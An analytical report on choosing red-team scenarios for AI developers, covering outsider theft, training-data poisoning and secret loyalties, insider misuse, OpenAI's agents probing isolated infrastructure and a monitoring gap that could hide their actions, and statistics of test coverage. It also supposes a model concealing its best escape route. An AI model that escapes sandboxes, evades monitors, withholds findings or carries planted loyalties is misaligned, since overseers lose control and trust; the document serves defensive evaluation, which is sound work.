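A test that starts with the attacker already inside examines the inner defences. It can show whether a stolen login is enough to reach the weights, whether anyone notices an intruder moving through the network, and whether a second barrier holds after the first has failed. Because it skips the break-in, it does not measure how likely the attacker was to be stopped before getting in, for example by staff reporting a bribe or guards stopping a visitor.

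A success by the red team is still strong evidence, because if ten contractors with a stolen login can copy the weights, a state agency with the same login almost certainly can. A failure is harder to interpret, because the contractors had a state's access but not its skill. A real OC5 team might get past the inner defences with methods the red team had never heard of. The test is therefore a bounding scenario only for attackers with the same access and no more skill than the red team, not for the OC5 attackers it was meant to represent.

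Giving the team more help can make up for some of its missing skill. The developer could simulate several unknown flaws instead of one, or give the team another six months. But somebody has to decide how much help is realistic, because too little makes the test easier to pass than a real attack would be to stop, and with enough help any team will succeed. Gekker and colleagues want intelligence about real adversaries to inform this decision. Private companies have little of it, which is a good reason for governments to run some of these exercises, as Gekker and colleagues also suggest. Nuclear regulators already stage mock attacks on power plants in much the same way.

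Gekker and colleagues also found no shared specification for top-tier tests of AI developers. Without one, a company can hire too few testers, forbid the tactics that a real attacker would use, and still announce that it passed. One developer's "state-level" test might be two weeks of remote hacking, while another's involves a year of malware, deception and attempts to enter buildings. Gekker and colleagues think a specification should set out the person-years of elite expertise, the budget, the permitted tactics, and when the company's security staff should not know about the test. It should also cover what happens after the test. In their example, the company has two weeks to fix urgent weaknesses and four weeks to fix high-priority ones, and is then retested. They also want the specification to cover weaknesses that the team noticed but couldn't exploit, which seems wise when the real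 attacker would be more skilled.

Three of the paper's twelve authors, including Gekker, work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming to AI developers and governments. They disclose that a specification of this kind could expand Irregular's market. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and expert workshop used for the paper's rankings. The specification ranked second for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. RAND arranged independent reviews and told the reviewers about this conflict of interest.

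The finding that commercial teams can't fully imitate the strongest states doesn't look self-serving, particularly as the paper also suggests that government teams could do better work. But the finding is based on expert judgement, not a trial comparing teams. RAND's 2024 study isn't independent support for it, because one of Irregular's founders co-wrote the study.

### Why tampering needs different testers

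RAND designed its catalogue to cover theft and left out attacks such as poisoning, in which someone slips harmful examples into a model's training data. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) address these other attacks in *AI Integrity*, distinguishing sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. For example, a subverted coding model might write subtly insecure software whenever it recognised that it was working on an American government project.

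The plausible attackers differ between theft and sabotage. For sabotage, Banerjee and Aarne consider states, insiders, terrorist organisations and misaligned AI systems, but leave out criminal gangs because tampering pays less than theft or ransom. A developer that chose a gang as its OC3 attacker would therefore have a plausible theft scenario but a rather unlikely sabotage scenario.

Tampering usually takes two stages. The attacker first gets into the developer's systems, through a network intrusion or an insider, and then alters the data or the model to change the model's behaviour without attracting attention. Professional intruders are good at the first stage but seldom know how training works, and the machine-learning specialists who understand the second may never have broken into a well-guarded network.

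Few people can both break into a developer's systems and corrupt a model, so Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the US government organise two separate exercises. In one, intelligence agency teams would try to reach the training data, computers and development systems. In the other, specialist firms would start with access and try to corrupt a model. The programme would begin with one or two volunteer companies, and participation could become mandatory in the third year for developers with large federal contracts.

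The precedent for these scenarios is Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team attacked American military networks and simulated attacks on infrastructure. The team used only publicly available tools and still exposed weaknesses across government, which helped lead to the creation of what became US Cyber Command. Its success was more alarming because it was less well equipped than a hostile state would be.

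Splitting the exercise does not test whether the intruders can gain the access that the specialists start with. The intruders might reach a data store but lack permission to change it, while the specialists begin their test with that permission. Both teams could then succeed even though no complete attack would work. The exercise could also miss a workable attack if the intruders find a kind of access that the specialists never thought to assume. Someone would have to compare the access the intruders obtained with the access the specialists were given.

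The specialists would begin with full access, knowledge of the defences and plenty of time, and lose some of these advantages in each later round. The developer would learn more from these rounds than from a single test with granted access. For example, if the specialists succeed when they know how the data filters work but fail when they don't, the protection depends on keeping the filters secret. Since a real attack could ruin an expensive training run, the specialists would work on isolated copies of the training system. Banerjee and Aarne say they aren't sure such copies are realistic enough.

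They are also unsure how to red-team the poisoning of pre-training data, the huge collection of text, much of it from the public internet, that a model learns from first. The poisoned data has to get past the filters, and its effect has to survive all the later stages of training. Testing this could require training a full-sized model on poisoned data. If the poisoning worked and nobody could remove its effects, the developer might have to start training again.

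Developers could run a cheaper test on small models. Banerjee and Aarne cite experiments by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The number of documents needed didn't grow with model size, which suggests that small models could serve as proxies. But leading models are far larger and go through much more training afterwards, so a developer would need evidence that the results carry over.

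This gap is worrying because the attack can be easy to attempt. Banerjee and Aarne describe how one security researcher, known as Pliny the Liberator, planted text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then bypass the model's safety training, although the researcher had never entered DeepSeek's systems. An exercise that gives a red team an employee's login and a map of the network imitates a much stronger attacker, but it would not include this route.

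### The developer's own models as attackers

AI developers now have to plan for attacks by their own AI agents, models that can use tools and carry out long tasks by themselves. Banerjee and Aarne thought the models of the time probably couldn't yet tamper with their successors' training, but might be able to soon. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

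RAND defines its attacker classes by number of people, time and budget, so AI agents don't fit neatly into them. A developer can run hundreds of copies of an agent at once, and the agents start work inside the company's systems. They resemble the insider in OC3 but may have the hacking skill of a much higher class.

OpenAI uses its own models to test for this attacker. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), teams of the company's strongest models continually try to reach the live internet, cross security boundaries, or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. The scenarios specify goals and the agents look for routes, which suits a problem where nobody can list the routes in advance. OpenAI had already conceded in July, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a long-running model might do.

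These tests also give the attacker some access at the start. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that the agents received code and configuration details and worked on isolated copies of OpenAI's infrastructure. Using copies lets a strong model attack in earnest safely, but the tests could miss a mistake that exists only in the live system.

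OpenAI had kept a few connections to outside networks for purposes such as logging. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as saying that the agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services, which gave them limited forms of internet access. The agents also found previously unknown software flaws and ways out of the isolated machines. OpenAI said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026) that the agents had found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors.

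This result is narrower than finding no route. It depends on the monitors catching an escape that the barriers fail to prevent, so the monitors need testing just as much. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a weakness in OpenAI's monitoring during a pilot review earlier in 2026. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that agents could have used it to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

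OpenAI changes its systems too often for periodic red-teaming to keep up, but a team of agents can test continuously and attack each new version soon after it appears. In August, the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was investing in this kind of automation. By October, it had reserved computing power for this testing and made the results part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether training can go ahead.

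However, the strongest model available for testing may be weaker than the one in training. If today's best model can't escape, earlier and less capable models probably can't either, but the next model should be better. The testers would have to keep testing the model during training, perhaps by including recent versions of it in the red team. A model that wanted to escape might have a reason not to report the best way out, so the developer would need to compare its findings with those of other models and of people.

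AI red teams also test only some of the ways outsiders could attack. Twelve of RAND's 38 attack vectors involve physical access or human sources. A software agent can help plan a burglary or write a convincing message to an employee, but it can't test whether a guard will stop a stranger at the door. A developer worried about attacks by states still needs people to run tests like that.

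## How are scenarios of misuse by a developer's own staff chosen?

A developer's own staff already have a badge, a login and a reason to be in the building. Some tests of outside attackers also start with an employee's login, but an outsider with a stolen login lacks the employee's knowledge of the company, the trust of colleagues and the standing to ask for more access.

Insiders get less attention than outsiders. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, write that most AI experts fail to consider insider risks, and that testing concentrates on models and neglects the organisations around them.

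### What insiders start with

An AI company's most capable model is often one that customers can't use yet. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that developers usually run new models internally for weeks or months before any release. For example, Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it.

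Some employees also work with "helpful-only" models, which lack the safety filters of the public versions. Developers have good reasons to make these models. For example, Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview in a trial measuring how much the model could help people with virology protocols, which would have been hard to measure if the model kept refusing. But an employee with access to such a version doesn't need a jailbreak, so evaluators can learn very little about what that employee could do from tests of the public product's safeguards.

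Insiders also know the defences. Banerjee and Aarne give an example based on the earlier finding that 250 malicious documents could plant a hidden trigger in fairly small models. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text, an outsider has to supply about 250,000 documents, which is still only about three millionths of the training data for a very large model. An employee who has read the filter's code might be able to write documents that it lets through, so 250 could be enough.

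### What insiders might want

Delaney and colleagues are concerned with three outcomes: someone copies a model's weights, uses an internal model to cause large-scale harm, or sabotages the company's AI research. If sabotage is separated from subversion, as Banerjee and Aarne do, there are four aims to test:

- **Theft** of weights or secrets, usually for somebody else.
- **Harmful use** of an internal model, for example to develop a weapon or run a large cyberattack.
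- **Sabotage** of a model or a research project.
- **Secret loyalty**, a hidden change that makes a model serve one person or group.

The last of these, a secret loyalty, is the least familiar. A simple version is a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave when it meets a particular trigger. In the full version, the model would pursue the interests of whoever it secretly serves in many kinds of situations, without any trigger. Banerjee and Aarne judged that backdoors were already feasible but that models weren't yet capable enough for the full version.

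An insider would probably plant a secret loyalty during post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour using mostly private data. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check this data less carefully than text from the internet. Checking may not be enough, because in an experiment they cite, called Phantom Transfer, an AI judge failed to filter out poisoned samples even after researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked.

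*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) focuses more on the leaders of an AI project. It argues that they could build systems that are secretly loyal to them, or keep the most powerful capabilities for themselves, and eventually use either advantage to seize power. An evaluator who assumes the insider is a resentful engineer would miss this possibility.

To judge whether an insider could cause such harm, Delaney and colleagues consider means, motive and opportunity. A company can study motive through background checks and records of security violations, but a red team can't, because its members are only pretending to be malicious. An insider scenario therefore has to assume motive and test means and opportunity. This seems reasonable, since Delaney and colleagues concede that even excellent vetting won't catch every foreign agent.

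### Two documented cases

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and began taking confidential files three years later, when a young Chinese technology company was courting him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The files described the hardware and software Google uses to train large AI models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, he moved more than 500 of them to his personal Google Cloud account over about a year. Prosecutors also said that while he was in China promoting his own company, he had an intern use his badge so that he appeared to be at the office.

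In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but let the trade-secret convictions stand. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

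Ding took five hundred files in a year, or about ten a week. A two-week exercise at this pace would involve about twenty files, which a monitoring system might reasonably not flag. To test whether a company would notice a thief like Ding, the red team has to work slowly for months, or the company has to replay a year of simulated activity through its monitoring.

An insider's aim can also be hard to record. In this case, the jury and the judge heard the same evidence but disagreed about whether it proved an intention to help a government. An evaluator who classified the case as "state espionage" would write a different scenario from one who classified it as "starting a rival business".

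In the second case, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa on 14 May 2025 in answer to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives along with each user's message. The company admitted that someone had got around its code review for such changes and promised new checks on employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI didn't say what had happened to the staff involved. The Decoder (2025) adds that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February.

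The change to Grok wasn't much of a secret loyalty, because users could hardly miss it. Someone trying to influence people quietly would have made Grok slightly more favourable to a cause, and only when the subject came up. The incident is good evidence that an insider could get past xAI's review, but it is weak evidence about whether anyone would have noticed a subtler change.

### A grid of 720 scenarios

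An evaluator could start by listing the options for each part of an insider scenario. The categories below are invented for illustration, but most companies would have similar ones.

| Part of the scenario | Options |
|---|---|
| Role (5) | Training staff, system administrators, contractors, office and sales staff, senior leaders |
| Asset (6) | Model weights, training data and code, instructions and filters of released products, internal models without public safeguards, monitoring systems, designs and research secrets |
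| Aim (4) | Theft, harmful use, sabotage, secret loyalty |
| Collusion (3) | Nobody, a colleague, an outside organisation |
| AI help (2) | With an internal model, without one |

This gives 5 × 6 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 720 cells, made up of 24 pairings of an asset with an aim, each in 30 versions. Some cells make no sense, such as stealing a monitoring system for its own sake, but the rest are still too many to test.

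The evaluator might keep only the pairings that could plausibly lead to a catastrophe. Suppose six remain: stealing the weights, replacing them with a secretly loyal version, sabotaging the training data and code, using that data and code to plant a secret loyalty, misusing an unguarded internal model, and disabling the monitoring. That leaves 180 cells.

The list now leaves out both documented cases, in which Ding took designs and someone altered Grok's instructions. Neither case was a catastrophe, but a gap in code review that lets someone insert a political opinion might also let someone switch off a safety filter. The evaluator should decide which scenarios to cut based on the worst an insider could do by the same route, although this is harder to judge than the importance of an asset.

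**Cutting by access.** Next, the evaluator checks who can actually reach each asset. Delaney and colleagues want companies to count the people at each level of access, with separate figures for using a model, retraining it and handling its weights, and for versions with reduced safety filters. Suppose the records show that:

- training staff and administrators can reach the weights
- training staff and contractors can change the training data and code
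- training staff and contractors can use the unguarded models
- only administrators can alter the monitoring

Eleven combinations of role, asset and aim remain. Each has six versions, so the grid is down to 66 cells.

This cut removes all office staff and senior leaders. Leaving out the office staff may be fair, although a salesperson could borrow a colleague's laptop. Leaving out the leaders is a mistake, because a chief executive with no access to the weights can tell someone with access to copy them. The evaluator should count the access people could obtain as well as the access they hold. If leaders could order someone to carry out any of the six pairings, including them adds 36 cells, for a total of 102.

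Finally, the evaluator might keep only scenarios that resemble something that has happened. If they must closely match the two cases above, none remain, because the first cut removed both. If stealing weights counts as close enough to stealing designs, one scenario remains, in which a member of the training staff takes the weights for an outside organisation without AI help.

One scenario is too few. As with attacks by outsiders, the record contains only cases that came to light, so it would not include a successful secret loyalty. It also provides little evidence about AI help, because Ding did his copying in 2022 and 2023, when AI models were far less useful to a thief. Past cases are therefore a much better reason to restore a scenario than to remove one. Here they justify restoring two pairings, theft of designs and tampering with a product's instructions, which brings the total to eight.

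A covering set could then have one scenario for each combination of the eight pairings and three forms of collusion, or 24 in all. The evaluator still has to choose a role for each scenario, normally the one with the most access.

Testing only insiders who have accomplices would shrink the set further, but it could miss weaknesses that a lone insider could exploit. A rule that two employees must approve a change stops a lone insider but may not stop a pair. However, a pair has to communicate, and either of them might have second thoughts and report the other. A company that catches conspirators through their messages could still miss someone working alone.

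AI help has a similar drawback for the insider. An internal model can find the right files or write the code, but the company may log every request, and the model might refuse. A red team should therefore have access to the model and be free not to use it. Delaney and colleagues suggest measuring how much more an internal model helps than a public one, which would show whether versions of a scenario where the insider uses AI need their own tests. The result will soon be out of date, because internal models change often. When a change seriously undermines a company's argument that internal use is safe, Delaney and colleagues want the company to produce a new argument within 14 days.

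Delaney and colleagues limit their guide to harm that insiders do through internal models. That suits the guide's purpose, but a company that used it as its only source of scenarios would have no reason to include a thief like Ding, who simply copied files.

### Which insiders company policies cover

A developer's safety policy may settle some of these choices before an evaluation begins. For example, Anthropic's security standard for models at its third risk level excluded insiders who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights, according to AI Lab Watch's 2025 critique, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. Anthropic added this exclusion just before it had to meet the standard, and AI Lab Watch presumes that the company couldn't meet the old version.

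AI Lab Watch also argues that excluding these employees weakens the promise about outsiders, because many attackers can hack an employee. This is a good objection, since a company that isn't secure against an engineer with access to the weights may not be secure against a gang that has taken over the engineer's account. The two threats aren't identical, though, because the engineer has advantages the gang lacks, such as knowing which actions would look odd.

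Anthropic's February 2026 risk report still placed "sophisticated insiders" outside the standard and said defending against them would take more security investment than the company had yet made. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, by contrast, says safeguards need to withstand malicious actors inside the company as well as outside it. Delaney and colleagues quote both documents.

OpenAI's wording is better as a goal, but it doesn't show that anyone has tested the safeguards against staff. AI Lab Watch complained in 2025 that OpenAI hadn't said which kinds of attacker it thought it was protected against. An evaluator can at least learn from Anthropic's exclusion in which scenarios the company expects its safeguards to fail.

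Google DeepMind said in 2025 that it had put in place the security its own framework recommended. The recommended level corresponded to RAND's SL2, which a company can meet without considering insiders. xAI claimed that its security could stop theft by "a motivated non-state actor". Read literally, that phrase includes xAI's own employees, but AI Lab Watch found the claim very implausible and said xAI had offered no justification for it.

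The law now requires more than some of these policies offered. According to Delaney and colleagues, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to protect against insider threats. Laws in California and New York require large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, but set no minimum standard. Neither the code nor these laws specify which insiders a company should imitate in a test.

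Delaney and colleagues recommend penetration tests that simulate attacks by insiders, including those working with a foreign intelligence service. They want companies to send the results to regulators in a confidential annex, since a detailed account of the defences could help a malicious employee. This confidentiality is sensible, but it means the public can't distinguish a company that runs these tests without disclosing them from one that doesn't run them.

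Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes a test relevant to secret loyalties. The company deliberately trained misaligned models, some openly destructive and some deceptive, to check whether its monitoring would detect them. Such a test can show whether the company would notice a corrupted model, but not whether an employee could corrupt one without being caught.

### When the suspect commissions the test

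Misuse by senior leaders is hard to test because they usually decide what the company tests. A chief executive is unlikely to ask a red team to test whether a chief executive could secretly take control of the company's models, and a security chief who proposed such a test might face retaliation.

Banerjee and Aarne think executives deserve particular scrutiny. Leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. They may also be especially tempted if a breakthrough gives their company a far more powerful model than anyone else has. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as examples of what can happen when powerful people escape accountability.

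An executive who wanted a secretly loyal model would need technical help, or an AI system that could replace it. Junior researchers have direct access to the training process but little authority. Banerjee and Aarne note that junior researchers' actions also attract less attention than an executive's. A scenario that combines the executive's authority with the researcher's access seems especially worth testing. In it, a senior leader asks a junior researcher to add data to a training run, gives a plausible commercial reason and says the matter is confidential.

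A two-person rule for approving the change offers little protection if both people report to the leader who requested it. The red team would need to find out whether anyone outside that chain of command must also approve it, and whether that person would have enough information to object.

Someone other than the executives therefore has to choose these scenarios and receive the results. The board could do it, unless the chief executive controls the board. In that case, a regulator or an outside evaluator with a guaranteed right to report would be better. An evaluator that the company can dismiss at will has much the same problem as the security chief.

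### The limits of testing staff

The most realistic test of employees would be to tempt them. For example, a red team could pose as a foreign company and offer an engineer money for a copy of the weights. But this would deceive someone who never agreed to take part, and it might induce an honest person with heavy debts to do something they would never otherwise do.

Asking staff for consent solves the ethical problem but invalidates the test, because hardly anyone accepts a bribe they know is fake. One compromise is to get general consent in advance by telling staff that tests will happen during the year, without saying when or how. This works tolerably well for fake phishing emails. It is much harder to justify for bribes, threats or invented friendships, and the results would apply only to the few people the red team approached.

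Privacy also limits how companies can monitor staff. A thorough search for insider threats might include private messages, personal finances and travel, but companies can't lawfully collect all of this everywhere. Staff who feel spied on may also become less willing to report worries about a colleague. Even for summary figures on employees flagged as risks, Delaney and colleagues ask companies to report only what employment and privacy law allows.

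Most of these difficulties disappear if the company tests its systems rather than its employees' loyalty. A volunteer with an ordinary engineer's permissions can try to copy a dummy file that the monitoring treats as model weights. Only the security team that should catch the volunteer doesn't know about the test. Banerjee and Aarne suggest something similar for training data, in which the company plants known malicious samples and checks whether the filters find them. An AI agent could also play the employee on an isolated copy of the company's systems.

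These tests can't show whether a nervous researcher would refuse an order from the chief executive. To examine that, a company can hold a tabletop exercise, in which the people who would handle an incident talk through an invented one. A facilitator might tell them that a senior leader has asked for an undocumented change to the training data, and ask what each of them would do next. The exercise is cheap, deceives nobody, and can cover scenarios too dangerous or insulting to stage. It can also reveal that participants each assumed someone else was responsible for checking.

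A tabletop exercise can miss flaws in a procedure because participants describe it as they believe it works. Before May 2025, xAI's staff could truthfully have told a facilitator that changes to Grok's instructions went through code review. They would have discovered that someone could bypass the review only if one of them had tried.

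## When can a chosen set stand in for every possible scenario?

Cutting a grid of 720 insider scenarios to 24 makes testing feasible but leaves 696 scenarios untested. If the company passes all 24, someone still has to argue that it would have passed the others. To support that argument, the evaluator can treat the tested scenarios as a random sample, test at least one scenario from every category, test the hardest case, or project a trend from the results.

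People who test ordinary software worked out much of the theory decades ago. Most of the trouble with applying it to safeguards arises because attackers look for faults, whereas software users run into them by accident.

### Random samples

Suppose a fraction θ of all attacks would succeed. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, give the chance that n independent random tests reveal at least one failure as

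1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ

All n tests therefore pass with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. To turn a clean run into an upper bound on θ, the evaluator looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − θ)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all n attacks fail, the 95% upper bound on the safeguards' failure rate is about 3/n for large n. The bound is about 1.5% after 200 failed attacks and 0.3% after 1,000, so halving it takes twice as many attacks.

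The formula holds only if the tests come from the same distribution as the real attacks. In Gaikwad's translation experiment, none of the 75 English requests succeeded. If those requests had been a random sample of everything attackers might type, the formula would give an upper bound of 3.9% on the success rate, but translations of the same requests appeared to succeed at more than twice that rate.

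*Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001), a review of software-testing research, gives several reasons why testers seldom know the right distribution. A new product has no users to observe, usage changes over time, and different customers use the same software differently. AI developers have all of these problems, and their most dangerous users also try to hide what they are doing.

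Even a perfect random sample is weak protection against an adaptive attacker. Imagine 1,000 scenarios, of which five would succeed, and an evaluator who tests 100 at random. The chance that all five are among the 900 untested scenarios is

900/1000 × 899/999 × 898/998 × 897/997 × 896/996 ≈ 0.59

So the evaluator misses every weakness about 59% of the time. The 3% bound from 100 clean tests is correct, because the true failure rate is 0.5%. But an attacker who studies the defence doesn't choose at random and needs only one of the five weaknesses. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the evaluator would have to test 450 scenarios, or 950 if only one scenario worked for the attacker.

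Clumsy attackers can also get through by persistence. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. For an observer who starts with no opinion about its reliability, they calculate the chance that it survives another t hours as

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

That is an even chance of lasting as long again. The same reasoning applies approximately to attempts instead of hours. If a red team has failed 200 times, there is about an even chance that at least one of the next 200 similar attempts will succeed. If the public makes 20,000 such attempts, the chance that they all fail is about 1%.

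### Very low failure rates

When a failure would be catastrophic, a bound of 1.5% is far too high. Hamlet and Taylor calculate that showing a failure rate below one in a million, with 99% confidence, takes about 4.6 million tests without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. An observer with no prior opinion would need to see a billion failure-free hours, about 114,000 years on a single machine, to believe there was an even chance that the next billion would also be failure-free.

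Someone who already has good reason to trust the system needs less testing, but then most of their confidence comes from that earlier trust. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the system must have a median time to failure of a million hours, but the test lasts a thousand hours. To conclude that the system meets this requirement, an observer essentially has to believe that it does before the test begins.

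A developer might base this belief on its track record. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has produced n successful products and no failures, an observer who knew nothing about the method beforehand should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a company whose last eight models were secure, that is 90%. They think this is probably optimistic because it assumes the new product resembles the old ones. A new AI model may differ from its predecessor in the abilities that worry evaluators.

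Finding and fixing faults helps, but with diminishing returns. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a military-style command and control system, total running time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In data they cite from other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

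A fix can introduce a new fault, so a clean record from before the fix is weaker evidence afterwards. This matters for AI developers that patch their safeguards daily. A fault that ordinary users would meet once in 5,000 years is no safer than any other if an attacker can work out how to trigger it.

### One test from every category

Partition testing, the software version of a covering set, means dividing all possible inputs into categories and testing some from each. If all the members of a category behaved alike, one test per category would be enough. Hamlet and Taylor call such a category homogeneous, but point out that to know a category is homogeneous, testers would already have to know that it doesn't mix successes with failures. They would then have a proof that the program works, or a list of its faults, and wouldn't need the test.

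Real categories are mixed, so Hamlet and Taylor simulated them. They built on a 1984 comparison by Duran and Ntafos, in which partition testing took one input from each of 25 categories and random testing took 25 inputs from anywhere. Partition testing found failures slightly more often. Across Hamlet and Taylor's variations on that model, random testing was always at least 80% as effective. In the original case, 32 random tests did as well as 25 partition tests.

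Dividing up the inputs also takes time that testers could spend running tests. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* makes this point about automated tools, where longer analysis can produce better tests but fewer of them.

Weyuker and Jeng explained the mixed results in a 1991 formal analysis, which Chen and colleagues summarise. Partition testing does well when some category contains a high concentration of failures, but it can do many times worse than random testing when the failures are in a large category that gets few tests. Weyuker and Jeng proved that it does at least as well as random testing if all categories are the same size and get equal numbers of tests. Chen and colleagues describe a more general rule of giving each category tests in proportion to its size.

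The invented case of 1,000 scenarios with five weaknesses shows how much the allocation matters. In each row the evaluator runs 100 tests.

| Division of the 1,000 scenarios | Allocation of the tests | Location of the five weaknesses | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | At random | Anywhere | 41% |
| Ten categories of 100 | Ten each | All in one category | 42% |
| One category of 910 and nine of 10 | Ten each | All in the large category | 5% |
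| One category of 910 and nine of 10 | 91 in the large category, one in each small one | All in the large category | 41% |
| A suspicious category of 20 and another of 980 | Ten in the suspicious category, 90 in the other | All in the suspicious category | 98% |

An evaluator who gives every category the same number of tests may be in the situation shown in the third row. This could easily happen with a list of attack types that has one entry for "jailbreaks" and nine for rare hardware attacks. The last row is by far the best, but the evaluator can reach it only by correctly guessing where the weaknesses are.

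Hamlet and Taylor recommend deliberately guessing where faults are likely and testing more there, which they call suspicion testing. They would give extra tests to code by the least experienced programmer, code that has failed before, late changes, and anything its designers feel uneasy about. Most of this applies directly to AI safeguards. A red team could ask the developer's engineers which classifier they trust least and test it first.

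Tests aimed at suspicious places are good at finding weaknesses, but a pass is hard to interpret because these tests don't resemble ordinary use and so can't supply the random sample that the statistical bound requires. Hamlet and Taylor calculate that one passed test in each of 100 categories gives high confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 25, roughly what 100 random tests would show. They still regard partition testing as the only way to look for catastrophic failures too rare for random tests to find. This is a good argument for using a covering set in misuse and security testing, as long as nobody reports the result as a low failure rate.

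### Combinations of categories

The five factors of the insider grid have 5, 6, 4, 3 and 2 options. An evaluator who tests each option once needs only six tests, but might never test a contractor together with the training data. Pairwise testing avoids this by including every pair of options from different factors in at least one test. The grid contains 155 such pairs, and each test covers ten of them.

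*Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays* (Colbourn, 2004) gives the product of the sizes of the two largest factors as a lower bound on the number of tests needed to cover every pair. Here it is 6 × 5 = 30, because each test has only one role and one asset, and there are 30 ways to combine them. Thirty tests, about 4% of the 720 cells, are also enough for this grid. The evaluator can test each combination of role and asset once and rotate the aims, forms of collusion and AI help so that the remaining pairs all appear.

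The savings can be much larger when there are many factors with few options. For ten factors with two options each, Colbourn shows a set of 13 tests that covers every combination of options for any three factors. Covering every combination of all ten factors would take 1,024 tests.

Such a small set is useful only if failures depend on few factors at a time, as they usually do in ordinary software. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, examined 329 error reports from a NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. In one earlier study, of 109 medical device recalls, testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the reported flaws. No failure in any of the studies depended on more than six conditions at once. Kuhn and colleagues write that if testers knew that no fault in a system depended on more than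 n conditions, testing every combination of n conditions would be "effectively equivalent to exhaustive testing."

But covering every pair of factors isn't always enough. In planning software for a NASA spacecraft, pairwise testing found over 80% of some kinds of bug but only about half of the bugs in the engine and interface. NIST therefore recommends covering combinations of four to six factors when testers need strong assurance. In the insider grid, covering every combination of three factors takes at least 120 tests, four factors takes at least 360, and five factors takes all 720. A developer following NIST's advice would have to test at least half the grid.

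Thirty tests leave at least 90 of the 120 combinations of role, asset and aim untested. One of those might be a contractor who uses access to the training data to plant a secret loyalty. The pairwise set would include each pair in that scenario (contractor and training data, contractor and secret loyalty, training data and secret loyalty), but possibly in three separate tests that the company passes for unrelated reasons.

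Kuhn and colleagues also set two requirements that attacks tend to violate: each factor must have few distinct values, and the software's behaviour must not depend on complex sequences of events. An intrusion is a sequence of events in which the intruder chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. Most of the evidence on interacting factors also comes from faults that people found during development or normal use, whereas an attacker has good reason to search for a combination of seven conditions that no ordinary user would produce.

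The result in a cell of the insider grid can also depend on who runs the test. A better volunteer may succeed where the first one failed, whereas a microwave oven with a faulty timer fails for anyone who enters the right settings.

### The hardest case

A bounding scenario avoids the need to cover so many cells if a safeguard that withstands it will also withstand easier scenarios, just as a bridge that holds a 40-tonne lorry will hold a 20-tonne one. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this reasoning requires continuity, so that similar conditions have similar effects, and an identifiable form of stress that engineers can increase. They add that software normally lacks both. For example, a filter that blocks a difficult request may let through an easy one with an odd spelling.

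Attackers must also be ranked by how hard they are to stop, which isn't always possible. Suppose one attacker is a system administrator who can open the model weights as part of the job but has never hacked anything, and another is an intelligence service's hacking team that has a stock of undisclosed software flaws but no login. Neither is the harder case, because the administrator has more access and the team has more skill.

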